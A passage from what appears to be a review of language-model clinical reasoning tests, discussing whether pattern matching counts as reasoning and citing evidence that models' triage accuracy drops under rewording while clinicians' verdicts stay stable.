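One objection is that these tests hold models to a standard that doctors do not meet. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease without working through the findings one by one. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compared people with 25 language models on everyday questions, argues that pattern matching is a mechanism both share.

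Pattern recognition can count as reasoning under the definition used here. A doctor who instantly thinks of endocarditis on seeing the murmur and the cultures meets the definition, as long as different findings would have led to a different diagnosis, and the same applies to a model. Patterns of clinical findings will usually be useful at another hospital, but patterns of order codes or stock phrases may not be.

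The objection does show why doctors should take the altered tests too. In EarlyDx, the clinician's results suggest that the models' difficulty with unnamed diagnoses is partly a weakness of the models, not just a result of hard cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) counts only cases where the clinicians' majority verdict stayed the same after a change in wording. In these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy on one triage decision fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the text had a more uncertain tone. The doctors may have relied on pattern recognition too, but their majority verdict did not change with the tone.
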